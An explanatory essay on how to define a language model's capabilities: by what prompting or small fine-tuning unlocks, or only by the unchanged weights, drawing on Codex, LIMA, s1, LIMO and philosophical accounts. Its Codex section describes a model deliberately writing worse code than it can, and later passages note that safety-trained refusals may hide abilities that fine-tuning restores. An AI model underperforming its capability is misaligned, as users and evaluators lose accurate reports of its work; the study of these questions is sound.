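# Defining a language model's capabilities by what limited fine-tuning or prompting can unlock

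## Definitions that count what a model could be made to do

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's capabilities as the tasks it can perform and how well it performs them "in specific conditions". A model may fail a task when a user first asks for it, but perform it well after someone rewords the request or trains the model briefly on a few examples. Researchers disagree about whether such a model had the capability before the change. Under a reachability definition it did, because a model has a capability if some allowed change, within a stated limit, brings it to a stated level of performance. The limit on the change is called the modification budget.

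### What there is to change

A language model's weights, or parameters, are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces for any input text, called the prompt. A prompt can be just a question, or it can include instructions and worked examples. Changing the prompt does not change the weights.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. The first, pretraining, takes the most computation. Bengio and colleagues describe it as running billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The algorithm adjusts the same weights in much the same way, so fine-tuning differs from pretraining mainly in scale.

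*LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, describes a way to fine-tune a model by freezing its original weights and training only small added matrices, called adapters. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter could be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and performed as well as full fine-tuning or better.

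Safety training makes a model refuse or avoid harmful requests. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a finished model. After either, the model may stop performing a task it used to perform. Whether it has lost the capability or only stopped showing it depends on how one defines "capability".

### The Codex definition

In 2021 OpenAI built Codex, a family of language models fine-tuned to write computer code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) mostly measures how often Codex's programs worked, but an appendix discusses whether Codex writes code as good as it could.

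They consider a model capable of a task X if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform X, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that people can make the model perform X by prompt engineering (looking for a better prompt), model surgery (changing the model's internals directly), fine-tuning with a "much smaller quantity of data" than pretraining took, or some other technique that harnesses latent capabilities instead of adding new ones. This wording could be criticized as circular. The second condition is that the model can do another task Y, and we know it needs to do X in order to do Y.

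Chen and colleagues needed the word "capable" to define "misaligned". Earlier writers had called a model aligned with its user if it intends to do what the user wants, but it is unclear in what sense a language model intends anything. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a measurable definition, in which a model is misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, and is capable both of outputting A and of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Without the capability condition, every mistake would count as misalignment, even when a model writes a buggy program because it is too weak to do better.

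Their test case was buggy code. They wrote solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug that let the code run without an error message but made it give the wrong answer. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three subtly buggy ones, or nothing. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code regardless of the examples helped only a little.

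Codex scored better when its prompt contained correct examples, so a change of prompt was enough to show that it was capable of better code. The rest of the argument had less evidence. To show that Codex could tell when a user wanted working code, Chen and colleagues assumed that it "could easily be fine-tuned" to detect the instruction, but they report no such fine-tuning. They also considered a rival explanation, that buggy prompts might be so unlike the training data that they left the model incapable of good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because Codex was trained on public code, which contains plenty of bad code.

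Beth Barnes, one of the paper's authors, restated the definition in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum and wrote that she would gladly fund people to look for misalignment in existing models. Her signs of "obvious misalignment" include a model performing worse than it is capable of, and its score rising significantly with a new prompt that wouldn't help a human because it adds no information about the task, such as one that recasts a question as a passage to complete. She also listed what she believed the largest models of the day could do, such as distinguishing common misconceptions from correct answers, and what they could not, such as mental arithmetic with more than a few digits. The lists are long out of date, but they show how the concept is applied. A 2021 model that repeated a popular misconception might be misaligned, because she believed such models could recognize the correct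 answer, but getting a long multiplication wrong would not suggest misalignment.

A commenter under the post doubted the condition about Y, arguing that someone who sees only inputs and outputs can never know that the model had to do X to get to Y, only that it did something whose result implies the result of X. The person who replied agreed that this requires assumptions about the model's internals, and added that a model might use knowledge in its plans that no prompt or fine-tuning could get it to state, much like people's subconscious knowledge. The Codex definition allows for this because each of its conditions is sufficient but not necessary, so a failed attempt to meet one does not show that the model lacks the capability.

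The same idea later became a way to test models. In the podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (AXRP, 2024), host Daniel Filan summed up the approach as taking a model and checking whether one can "fine tune it and prompt it in some way" so that it completes a whole practical task, such as setting up a Bitcoin address on a new computer.

### The general form

Leave out the particular techniques and the definition has this shape:

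A model M has capability T at level δ within budget b if there is an allowed change a with cost(a) ≤ b and score_T(a(M)) ≥ δ.

Here a(M) is the model after the change and score_T is its score on the task. Raising the budget b can only add capabilities, and raising δ can only remove them. The definition stops being useful at extreme budgets. With a budget of zero, a model has only the capabilities it shows as released. With an unlimited budget, somebody could replace all its weights with those of a better model of the same design, so every model of that design would have every capability that any of them has. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the definition that measures the size of the change in bits.

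The score also has to be measured the same way before and after the change. With the same weights, Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked. A fair comparison therefore allows the same number of attempts, and the same computation per answer, before and after.

A definition of this kind must specify which changes to allow. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal signals while it runs) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By that definition, a model that needs five fine-tuning examples lacks the capability, though it may well have it by the Codex definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also averages the score over a range of prompts, whereas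 the general form takes the best change anyone could make. Because a prompt can contain the answer, some prompts need to be excluded, and one way to do that is to ask, as Barnes does, whether the new prompt would have helped a person too.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that people who consider adaptation a small change have measured its size in different ways. Some count training examples, and in one experiment 1,000 were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Others cite the share of parameters involved, which is under 1% with LoRA, or note that a good prompt sometimes works with no change to the weights. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses the length of a "soft prompt", a string of artificial tokens (the word-like pieces in which a model takes in text) whose values an algorithm tunes while the weights stay fixed. By this measure, getting a model to repeat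 a single token was easy, while at chess the model kept benefiting from more tokens, into the hundreds. These measures can disagree, since a tiny adapter trained on a billion examples would be a small change in parameters but would use an enormous amount of data.

The definition requires fine-tuning to be "much smaller" than pretraining but doesn't say by how much. Pretraining can run to trillions of examples, and even a very large amount of training can be called fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues made Codex by training GPT models on 100 billion tokens of code. GPT models without that training solved almost none of the test problems. To the researchers' surprise, starting from a pretrained model sped up learning but didn't improve the final results. They suggested that there was perhaps so much fine-tuning data that the head start didn't matter. It would be odd to conclude that the original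 GPT models could already program as well as Codex, but the definition contains no number that rules this out. A commenter on Barnes's post admitted having no precise definition of fine-tuning so minimal that it reveals what a model knew without adding to it. The definition also leaves the level δ open. Codex solved 28.8% of the test problems, which makes it able to write Python for some purposes but not for others.

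Finally, the Codex wording, "It can be made to perform task X", does not specify who has to find and make the change. Someone using a chat window can change only the prompt. The developer can also fine-tune the model, and so can anyone with suitable hardware if the weights are published, though the developer probably has better data. A small change that would work may also exist without anyone having found it.

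### Four scores and several verdicts

As a made-up example, suppose a model scores 5% on a test as released, 8% with a better prompt, 60% after fine-tuning on 50 examples, and 90% after fine-tuning on 50,000. Suppose also that each score is the best possible within its budget, and that a larger budget includes everything a smaller one allows. The verdicts are as follows.

| Budget b | Best score | Capable at δ = 8%? | Capable at δ = 50%? | Capable at δ = 80%? |
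|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | No | No | No |
| A new prompt | 8% | Yes | No | No |
| 50 examples | 60% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50,000 examples | 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two people can accept every score in the table and still disagree about whether the model has the capability. If both allow 50 fine-tuning examples, the one who requires a score of 50% will say that it does, and the one who requires 80% will say that it does not. A third person, who allows only prompting, will also say that it does not. The Codex wording does not settle which of them is right, though it favors a generous limit on fine-tuning. At 200 tokens each, even the 50,000 examples come to 10 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the number used to fine-tune Codex.

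The table doesn't show whether the model has the capability at the 80% level with a budget of 1,000 examples. The score passes 80% somewhere between 50 and 50,000 examples, but the four measurements don't show where. The table also assumes that each score is the best possible for its budget, which is a large assumption. In practice, 60% would only be the best score anyone had so far got with 50 examples. If a better-chosen 50 gave 85%, then under the general form the released model would have had the capability at the 80% level all along, and the "no" in the table would have been wrong. The "yes" entries can't be wrong in this way, because one successful change is enough to establish them.

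People who look at scores like these define a model's capabilities in five ways. Some count what a small change unlocks, so they credit the released model with a skill that appears after 50 examples. Others count only what the unchanged weights can do, so they treat a better prompt as a test of the same model and fine-tuning as producing a different one. A third group looks at the computation inside the model. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that fine-tuning can leave a pretrained capability in place under a "wrapper", and that removing the wrapper restores the old performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled way to pick a single b and δ, so they state how large a change each level of performance requires. People who worry about misuse can limit the size of the change according to who might make it. For a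 well-funded attacker, that may mean using the bottom row of the table.

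## The case for counting what a small change unlocks

People who favor reachability definitions begin by arguing that a single failure proves little. When a model answers a question wrongly, asking it another way often works, so the tester has learned only that one way of asking failed.

### How much depends on the prompt

A test prompt usually shows the model a few solved examples before the real question, separated by a line break or some other character. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only this character, trying 30 options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from history to mathematics, scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, three small models with published weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 69% across the 30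 characters, but scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?". Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a tester who used the question mark would have concluded that GPT-4o knew almost none of the material.

A Llama model nearly nine times larger scored higher but was just as sensitive. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, though this adds no information about history or mathematics. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that small changes in formatting made a difference of 76 points in LLaMA-2-13B. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

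Some of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 differently worded prompts. On a set of school science questions, they first used a common automatic method that counts the option the model rates most probable as its answer. Gemma-2's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When they let the model answer freely and had another language model judge whether its answer matched the correct one, Gemma-2 averaged 90% and hardly varied across prompts. Human graders checked a sample from all six benchmarks and found that for 73% of the questions, the answers to the 12 prompts were either all right or all wrong.

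The older numbers may overstate how much rewording a prompt unlocks, because Gemma-2 could answer most of those questions all along. But a tester who saw only the 25% would have been wrong about Gemma-2, and the wording did change the result for about a quarter of the questions that people graded.

Failure to unlock a capability is better evidence that the model lacks it when the search was long and varied. METR, Beth Barnes's organisation, tests models for dangerous capabilities. It examined GPT-4 before release but could not fine-tune it. Barnes told the AXRP podcast in 2024 that this left the testers "very limited", partly because a model can look much less intelligent when prompted in a different text format from the one it was trained on. She also knew of no systematic way to rule out a trick nobody had tried. But METR had forecast how often the public would get GPT-4 to do things METR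 had thought impossible, and the result was at the low end of the forecast.

### Who can make the change

A developer deciding whether to release a model should not rely on its score before fine-tuning, because users may be able to fine-tune it themselves. The made-up model in the previous section scored 5% as released and 60% after fine-tuning on 50 examples. Suppose the task is dangerous and the developer publishes the weights because 5% seems safe. Anyone who downloads them can do the same fine-tuning. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change a model using their own examples without having the weights.

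*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on accountability for offensive uses of AI, treats a provider's own test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since other people may later get more out of it. It recommends that providers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and that they try to elicit the capability before releasing a model they won't control afterward, such as one with open weights. It also acknowledges that a provider who can't tell what others will elicit has a good reason to restrict access.

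This argument is about risk and does not settle what "capability" should mean. Someone could consider the fine-tuned model a different model with a new capability and still want the developer to test it before publishing the weights. The argument is also weaker for a model that people can use only through a chat window.

### A thousand examples

Another argument is that if a model performs well after a fine-tuning run that was tiny compared with pretraining, most of what it needed was presumably already in its weights.

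The best-known version of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Alignment, by which they meant training a model to work as an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

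"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a pretrained-only LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote most of the others themselves, which they called "laborious". The version they kept had gone through the examples at most ten times, or up to 7.5 million tokens. Large models of that time were pretrained on roughly a trillion tokens, more than 130,000 times as many.

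Crowd workers then compared answers to 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Votes like these partly measure how good an answer looks. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples won more votes on math problems than one fine-tuned on 1,000 math examples, even though it got many of the problems wrong. LIMA is therefore good evidence that a few examples can change a model's style, but weaker evidence that they can unlock a difficult skill.

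In early 2025 two teams each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters and published weights, and tested it on competition mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Both used AIME24, the 30 problems from a 2024 American contest for strong high-school students.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 of these for quality, difficulty and variety. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, compared with 394 for all 59,000. Many people who might download a model's weights could easily do the smaller run.

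In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817, mainly by discarding those that existing models could solve easily. They collected solutions from people and from models such as DeepSeek-R1, then chose the ones whose steps were best explained and checked. They also used the 817 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same design and size as Qwen2.5-32B but poorer pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

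| Team | Model | Fine-tuning examples | Score on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | None | 26.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 drawn at random from the pool | 36.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 selected | 50.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | All 59,000 | 53.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | None | 16.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 817 selected | 57.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 100,000 from an existing collection | 6.5% |
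| | Qwen2.5-32B | 114,000 from another collection | 50.2% |
| | Qwen1.5-32B | The same 817 | 10.0% |

Both teams concluded that the fine-tuning had drawn out something the model already had. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was "already present" after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". The Qwen1.5 result is probably the best evidence, because fine-tuning this differently pretrained model on the same examples gave a score of 10.0% instead of 57.1%. The s1 model is also unlikely to have learned mostly mathematical facts from its 1,000 example solutions, since only 53.6% of them were correct by the team's own grading. LIMO's examples included no Chinese problems, yet the model's score on a Chinese high-school contest rose from 27.3% to 75.4%.

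The scores call for some caution because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, and the two teams got results ten points apart for the same model before any fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the model one attempt at each problem. Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 attempts, which is more reliable, and also found a gain from 79.4% to 94.8% on a separate set of 500 problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes retesting reasoning models on AIME24 with ten random seeds.

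The larger difficulty is that the fine-tuned models write longer answers, and so use more computation on each problem. Ye and colleagues hold that a few examples will work only if a model has both knowledge from pretraining and room for long reasoning. Their 57.1% therefore reflects the examples and the extra computation together. Muennighoff and colleagues tested one way of giving the original model more computation. They let it answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below the fine-tuned model. When they made the fine-tuned model reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, its score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% with no further change to the weights.

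Later work has mostly confirmed that small training sets can be enough. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often sufficient for reasoning, and that ten have worked in extreme cases. Researchers still disagree about why. Some studies in the survey suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model sets out its reasoning, while others find that it increases the number of problems the model can solve at all.

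### What published tests leave out

If a score depends this much on how the tester prompted or trained the model, readers need to know what the tester did. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without this information is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They want papers to report details including the exact model version, the prompting strategy, whether the model could use tools, and whether it was in reasoning mode, where a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

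Researchers searched a large research database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and used a language model to sort the 112,303 results. Of these, 18,574 tested a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and programming. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. Of the 524 full texts the researchers could check for this, 21.2% did. Most full texts (71.9%) described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18%) gave every setting that applied. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

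The models were also old. Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far they trailed the best model using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

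Using an outdated model is a different problem from using a poor prompt, because replacing GPT-3.5 with a newer model is not a small change to GPT-3.5. The missing settings matter more for reachability. But the audit did not repeat any of the tests, so it does not show how many of the reported failures a better prompt would have reversed. Gringras and Salahshoor also expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best available, but they did not find this. Their argument also does not favor reachability definitions in particular, because somebody who counts only what the unchanged weights can do needs the same information to interpret a score.

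### Whether this inflates capabilities

Proponents argue that limiting the amount of fine-tuning keeps the definition from crediting models with skills they do not have. Suppose a model counts as capable if fine-tuning on at most 817 examples raises its score on AIME24 to at least 50%. After fine-tuning on LIMO's examples, Qwen2.5-32B meets this standard and Qwen1.5-32B falls far short, even though the two models have the same size and design.

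On AXRP, Daniel Filan raised a related worry about prompts, that the intellectual work may have gone into finding exactly the right one. Barnes replied that testers should develop their prompts and other methods on one set of tasks and measure performance on another. In Filan's example, the tester would work on 10 of 50 tasks and then run the model on the other 40, where a prompt that merely contains the answers to the first 10 would not help.

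These replies are reasonable, but they depend on choosing a good limit, and a count of examples can leave out much of the work behind them. The LIMO team searched tens of millions of problems to find its 817, and both teams used solutions from stronger models. With 1,000 examples chosen at random from the s1 pool, the score was 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who measure changes in bits, likewise count the finished program that adapts the model but not the procedure that produced it. Leaving out the search is defensible because it has to be done only once, and the LIMO and s1 teams have published their data so that others don't have to repeat it.

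The three arguments also support different limits. Models' sensitivity to prompts is a reason to try other prompts, but not to allow fine-tuning. The argument from access allows any change that people with the weights have the resources to make, which might include enough training to teach the model something new. The comparison with pretraining favors changes that use much less compute than pretraining did, but it doesn't supply a cutoff, since the 7 chip-hours for the s1 selection and the 394 for the full pool are both tiny by that standard. Someone who accepts all three arguments still has to justify setting the limit at 50 examples, 1,000, or 50,000.

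## The case for counting only what the unchanged weights can do

Allowing no fine-tuning avoids having to choose a limit on the number of training examples, such as 50 or 50,000. Under this rule, a tester may still try different prompts, but a skill that appears only after the weights change belongs to a new model. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin defend a view of this kind in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*.

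### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have long explained what people can do by what they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this "conditional analysis" to language models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries still has that ability in a dark room, even though he would often get them wrong. Similarly, a bad prompt may hide a model's capability. The prompt and the method for choosing each output token are background conditions of a test, like the lighting in the room.

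Harding and Sharadin reject the simpler definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions, because a model can be right by coincidence. They suspect that most machine-learning researchers assume this definition. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34, the answer will be correct, but the model has not added anything. They also cite the real case of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It did so largely by simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where those rules give the wrong answer.

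Their definition therefore adds a condition:

A model can do X if there are background conditions under which, across questions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation for that output is that the model was attempting X.

A tester can check whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input in two ways. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester only rewords the question, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The model with instructions to output 57 would give the same answer for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. A model whose sums always come out one too high would pass both checks, so it is trying to add but failing.

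The tester then discards every output that isn't an attempt and counts successes among the rest. This suits models that have had safety training. Harding and Sharadin think such training mostly leaves a model able to write hate speech, for example, but makes it attempt to do so far less often. However, discarding outputs can overstate a model's ability. A model that attempts only the 20 easiest of 100 problems and solves 19 would score 95%. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, but they set no minimum.

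A harder case is safety training so effective that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin would want to say that the model has lost the ability, yet perhaps it would still succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a condition from the literature on human abilities, that some action leading to X must be "practically available" to the model, meaning that the model has a real chance of producing it. The model would then lack the capability even if fine-tuning on ten examples would bring it back, whereas under the Codex definition it would still have it.

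### Whether fine-tuning makes a new model

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, that is, by the function it computes from input tokens to scores for the next token. The same model can run on different chips, but fine-tuning it produces a new model. They consider this the only principled option, because fine-tuning is training that starts from the old weights and differs from other training only in degree. If so, any limit above zero on how much fine-tuning to allow is somewhat arbitrary. But with a limit of zero, one training step that changed each weight by a millionth would make a new model, though nobody would expect its capabilities to differ.

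Harding and Sharadin do allow testers to fine-tune. If a model does X after fine-tuning that used very little computation compared with its original training, they count this as "indirect evidence" that it could already do X. They suggest that the computation required might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. Supporters of reachability definitions could run the same experiment and would credit the released model with the capability. Harding and Sharadin would conclude only that some prompt would probably have worked on the released model, and that conclusion could be mistaken.

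They also admit that where to draw a model's boundary is largely a matter of convention. As a guide, they count whatever stays fixed across all tests of a model as part of it. Testers vary the prompt and usually keep the weights fixed. But if fine-tuning became a routine part of testing, the weights would vary too, and by the same guide, it would make more sense to identify a model by its starting weights. It would be strange if GPT-4's capabilities depended on whether OpenAI had let METR fine-tune it.

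### Being able to learn and being able to do

Aristotle draws the distinction behind this view in *On the Soul*, where he separates three senses in which someone can be "a knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of being that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in the second sense, because they can use that knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Someone who is using it at this moment is a knower in the fullest sense. Learning grammar changes a person through instruction, but using it changes them only in a quite different sense, if at all. Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder. He adds that whatever leads a person from having knowledge to using it should be called something other than teaching.

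Applied to language models, this distinction suggests that prompting gets a model to use abilities it already has, while fine-tuning teaches it new ones. A model that could learn chemistry from 50,000 examples is then like a person who has never studied grammar: it can acquire the ability but doesn't yet have it. But the distinction doesn't show that all fine-tuning is teaching. If 50 examples merely remove something that was keeping the model from using a skill, the change is closer to getting a grammarian to speak. Supporters of reachability definitions also distinguish elicitation from teaching, but they think some fine-tuning is elicitation.

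In a 1976 paper on time travel, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish in a sense in which an ape can't, because he had the right larynx and nervous system. But he had never learned the language, so he would have been no use as an interpreter in Helsinki. Lewis held that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. Similarly, a model may be able to do a task given its architecture but not given its exact weights. Lewis advised choosing one sense and not wavering between them, but this doesn't settle which sense "capability" should have. Someone who needs an interpreter today has no use for a person who could learn Finnish, but a developer about to publish a model's weights has reason to care what others could train it to do.

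Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that compatibility is too weak a test. There is no logical contradiction in an ape speaking Finnish, or a person who never learned it, so Lewis's account wrongly implies that both can. Garrett also describes a later account, from notes that came to light after Lewis's death. On this account, someone can do a thing if there is no obstacle, meaning a preventing cause that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". This is close to a reachability definition with a small budget. Learning Finnish takes more than a little difference, so a person who never learned it can't speak it, but a model that needs five examples might well count as capable.

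### Whether every model can do everything

Critics also argue that reachability definitions make capabilities trivial. With enough data and training, almost any large network will learn almost any task, so we would learn nothing from being told that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin make a parallel argument about success by luck, using the example of a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. The program has some chance of producing any text a language model could write, but hardly anyone would say it can write essays.

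Defenders of reachability definitions usually reply that these definitions limit the amount of training. The contrast between the two Qwen models fine-tuned on LIMO's examples suggests that this reply holds for difficult skills.

A limit on the number of examples works less well for small tasks. Suppose the task is to give the telephone number of a person who doesn't exist. One example, repeated a few times, could probably teach the number to almost any language model. Under a limit of 50 examples, nearly every model would therefore count as knowing the number even before anyone had made it up. Barnes's advice to test on tasks outside the development set doesn't help, because there is only one question to ask. The limit has to be small compared with what the task requires someone to learn, so a single number of examples won't work for all tasks. Allowing only prompts doesn't entirely solve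 the problem either, since a prompt can contain the telephone number.

### Changing the input but not the weights

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Ross Nordby gives a practical reason for changing only the input. LoRA and similar methods change a model's internals, so they might introduce capabilities that the original model lacked. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so anything it brings out is something the original model can do with the right input. The tuning algorithm also uses the weights to work out which adjustments to the soft prompt would help, so it can search more thoroughly than a person typing ordinary prompts.

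Nordby also tried soft prompts on plain text prediction, the models' original training task. The smallest model's average error on text like its training data was 3.41 both with and without a 64-token soft prompt. So soft prompts don't improve everything, though this result is only weak evidence about whether they could teach a model something new.

A soft prompt is itself the product of training. If a model represents each token with 1,024 numbers, a 64-token soft prompt contains 65,536 trained numbers, the same as a rank-8 LoRA adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. The unchanged weights can do whatever the soft prompt brings out, but some of the necessary information may have come from the prompt.

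Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, allow steering as well as prompting before they call a capability absent. Their method compares the internal signals of two versions of one model, with and without a skill, then converts the difference to fit another model and adds it while that model runs. They took the difference between the pretrained and post-trained versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and added it to a pretrained Qwen3 model with 14 billion. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%. Its own post-trained version scored 67.8%, but this is a weak comparison because the smaller model's post-trained version scored 75.6%.

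The larger model already had a prompt to reason step by step, so steering brought out something this prompt had not. Balasubramanian and colleagues had classified mathematical reasoning as a capability that further training improves substantially, and they acknowledge that steering's success leaves their definitions "functionally incomplete".

Steering also makes it harder to say what counts as an unchanged model. The weights stay the same, but the added numbers change the function from input to output, much as a small change to the weights would. Harding and Sharadin equate a model with that function, so they would presumably have to call the steered model a new one. The added numbers also came from a model that had the further training, so they may carry some of that training's benefit.

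### Some wording, the average wording or every wording

Even someone who allows only ordinary prompts has to decide how many of them must work. Harding and Sharadin ask for one set of conditions under which the model succeeds reliably across questions. Balasubramanian and colleagues average over prompts and require that small changes in wording make little difference. A stricter rule would require the model to succeed with every reasonable wording.

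Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, provide figures for comparing these rules. They had a language model paraphrase questions from four tests, used automatic checks to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning, and gave the results to 13 models. When people judged about 1,250 of the paraphrases, they agreed with the checks at least 92% of the time on each test. The models answered each wording once, without random variation. These are scores for three of them on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions:

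| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |

If the required score is 50%, GPT-4.1 has the capability under every rule. GPT-4o has it unless every wording must work, and Qwen3-4B has it only if one successful wording is enough. The average across wordings is close to the original score for all three models, so a tester who cares about the average loses little by using only the original wording.

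The "at least one" column is more generous than Harding and Sharadin's rule because it picks the best wording separately for each question. No single way of asking would necessarily get 85.7% from GPT-4.1, and a user who didn't know the answers couldn't tell which wording had worked. Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. On a set of short factual questions, this raised GPT-4.1's score only from 39.4% to 41.8% and lowered GPT-4o's from 20.9% to 18.4%.

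Faghih and colleagues argue that one correct answer is good evidence of knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to an open question. This argument is convincing when thousands of answers are plausible, but less so when only a few are. If a model had an independent 10% chance of being right on each of nine wordings, it would get at least one right 61% of the time. If the chance were 95%, it would get all nine right only 63% of the time. Adding more wordings tends to raise the "at least one" score and lower the "every" score, even though the model stays the same. Nine wordings also give the model nine attempts, so a fair test of whether rewording helps would compare them with nine randomly varied answers to the original question.

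Which rule to use depends partly on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions would want to know how often it answers correctly however a question is worded, because patients won't all ask the same way.

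## The case for looking at the computation inside the model

Some people count whatever a small change can unlock as a capability, and others count only what the model can do with its weights unchanged. Both groups judge a model by its output. A third view is that a model has a capability if its weights contain the computation that performs the task, even if its output never shows it. On this view, how easily a capability can be unlocked matters only as evidence that the computation was already there.

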